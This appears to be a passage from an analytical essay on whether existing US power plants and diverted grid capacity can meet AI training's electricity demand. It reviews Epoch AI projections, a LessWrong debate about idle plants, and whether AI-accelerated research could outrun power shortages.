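Epoch AI gives existing plants a larger role, at least for single training runs. Its *Power Demands of Frontier AI Training* projects that the largest run will need 4–16 GW by 2030, but doesn't model whether anyone can supply it. Finding that much power at one site is hard. The head of the US utility NextEra said in 2024 that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work".

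Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* proposes linking smaller data centers near existing plants that each have a few hundred megawatts to spare. Developers have already trained models across sites 15–50 miles apart, according to EPRI. If the method works over longer distances, the 15–35 GW available from diversion could power the largest training run in 2030, but only a small part of all AI.

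A government could also divert power from one AI company to another. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* finds that putting existing chips under one organization would bring the largest training runs forward by about a year, which is more time than 50 GW of diverted power would save in the main calculation. Pooling the chips would need no new connections, but every other AI project would lose its computing power.

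### The LessWrong argument over idle plants

In a June 2024 LessWrong post, *Actually, Power Plants May Be an AI Training Bottleneck*, Lao Mein (2024) argued that AI would need a wave of new US power plants, because AI chips run around the clock and so each one raises peak demand. Lao Mein assumed that companies would install 5 million H100 chips a year in the United States from 2024 to 2026, and that each would use 2 kW, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Those chips would draw 30 GW by the end of 2026, or 6 percent of average US generation. Gas plants take two to three years to build, so companies would have had to start building about 30 GW of them in January 2024, close to the most capacity the country had ever added in a year.

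The main reply was that 500 GW is only the average output of power plants that can produce over 1,000 GW. If data centers shut down during rare peaks in demand, existing plants could meet much more demand the rest of the time, as they already did for bitcoin miners. Another commenter claimed that current plants could generate over 20 percent more electricity, with backup generators covering the peaks. That is plausible as a yearly total, since idle coal plants alone could add about 790 TWh, or nearly 20 percent.

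At Texas prices, power for one H100 costs about $1,800 a year, while the chip loses perhaps $8,000 in value that year. Idling it for a tenth of the year would therefore waste $800. Deep cuts for 50 GW of well-placed load would be needed for far less than a tenth of the year.

Lao Mein then conceded that AI training probably wouldn't cause an actual shortage and that gas plants would be built faster than the post had assumed. The second concession now looks wrong because of long waits for gas turbines.

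The post's deadline has now arrived. AI grew about as fast as Lao Mein expected, and existing plants supplied most of the power, so the idle-capacity reply was right about energy. But the reply depended on data centers switching off at peak demand, and few have agreed to. Most connected as ordinary firm load, which helped push PJM's reserve margin below its target and raise its capacity price more than tenfold. Lao Mein was right that this kind of load needs new plants, but the lack of them has led to higher bills and longer waits rather than stopping AI.

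A similar forum post, *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, gave a 33 percent chance that limited access to energy would sharply slow growth in training runs. Its author later added that the claim was probably wrong, because companies could spread training over several sites.

### Is a short delay enough if AI speeds things up?

People who expect very fast progress can reply that eight months is plenty. In *AI 2027*, AI makes AI research four times faster in early 2027 and 2,000 times faster by the end of the year. If that happened, the diverted power would only have to last until AI found a way to use less power or generate more.

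The argument is strongest for efficiency. Measured growth in power demand already includes the usual efficiency improvements, so only faster improvements would help. If AI researchers doubled the computing done per watt, on top of the normal trend, they would gain a full year of annual doubling, no matter when they did it. If AI were drawing 225 GW, that would be equivalent to adding another 225 GW of supply. Better software could do this on chips already installed, while better chips would have to wait for packaging and memory. Companies might respond by running more AI instead of saving power, as CSIS thinks they did after the Chinese company DeepSeek cut the cost of training. That would be bad for the grid, but it wouldn't slow AI growth in the scenario.

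The case that diversion buys time for faster construction is weaker. Suppose AI helps companies double construction from 50 to 100 GW a year, starting two and a half years from now. Without diversion, the shortage begins before the extra plants are built. With 50 GW of diversion, it begins after 3.2 years, compared with 2.9 if construction doesn't double, so the doubling delays the shortage by only about four months. A longer delay would require construction to keep doubling, which takes more turbine and transformer factories and more electricians.

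AI could help sooner by speeding up grid connection studies, which RAND describes as slow and manual. RAND estimates that fixing the connection process would unlock 65–130 GW by 2030, more than any diversion route could supply in three years. Regulators and grid operators would still have to accept the studies' results.

Diversion may also be too slow for a scenario this fast. *AI 2027* ends its main race in December 2027, about a year from now, and operators could divert perhaps 1–10 GW by then. For AI that already draws 60 GW and doubles its demand every year, that much power would cover nine days to three months of growth.
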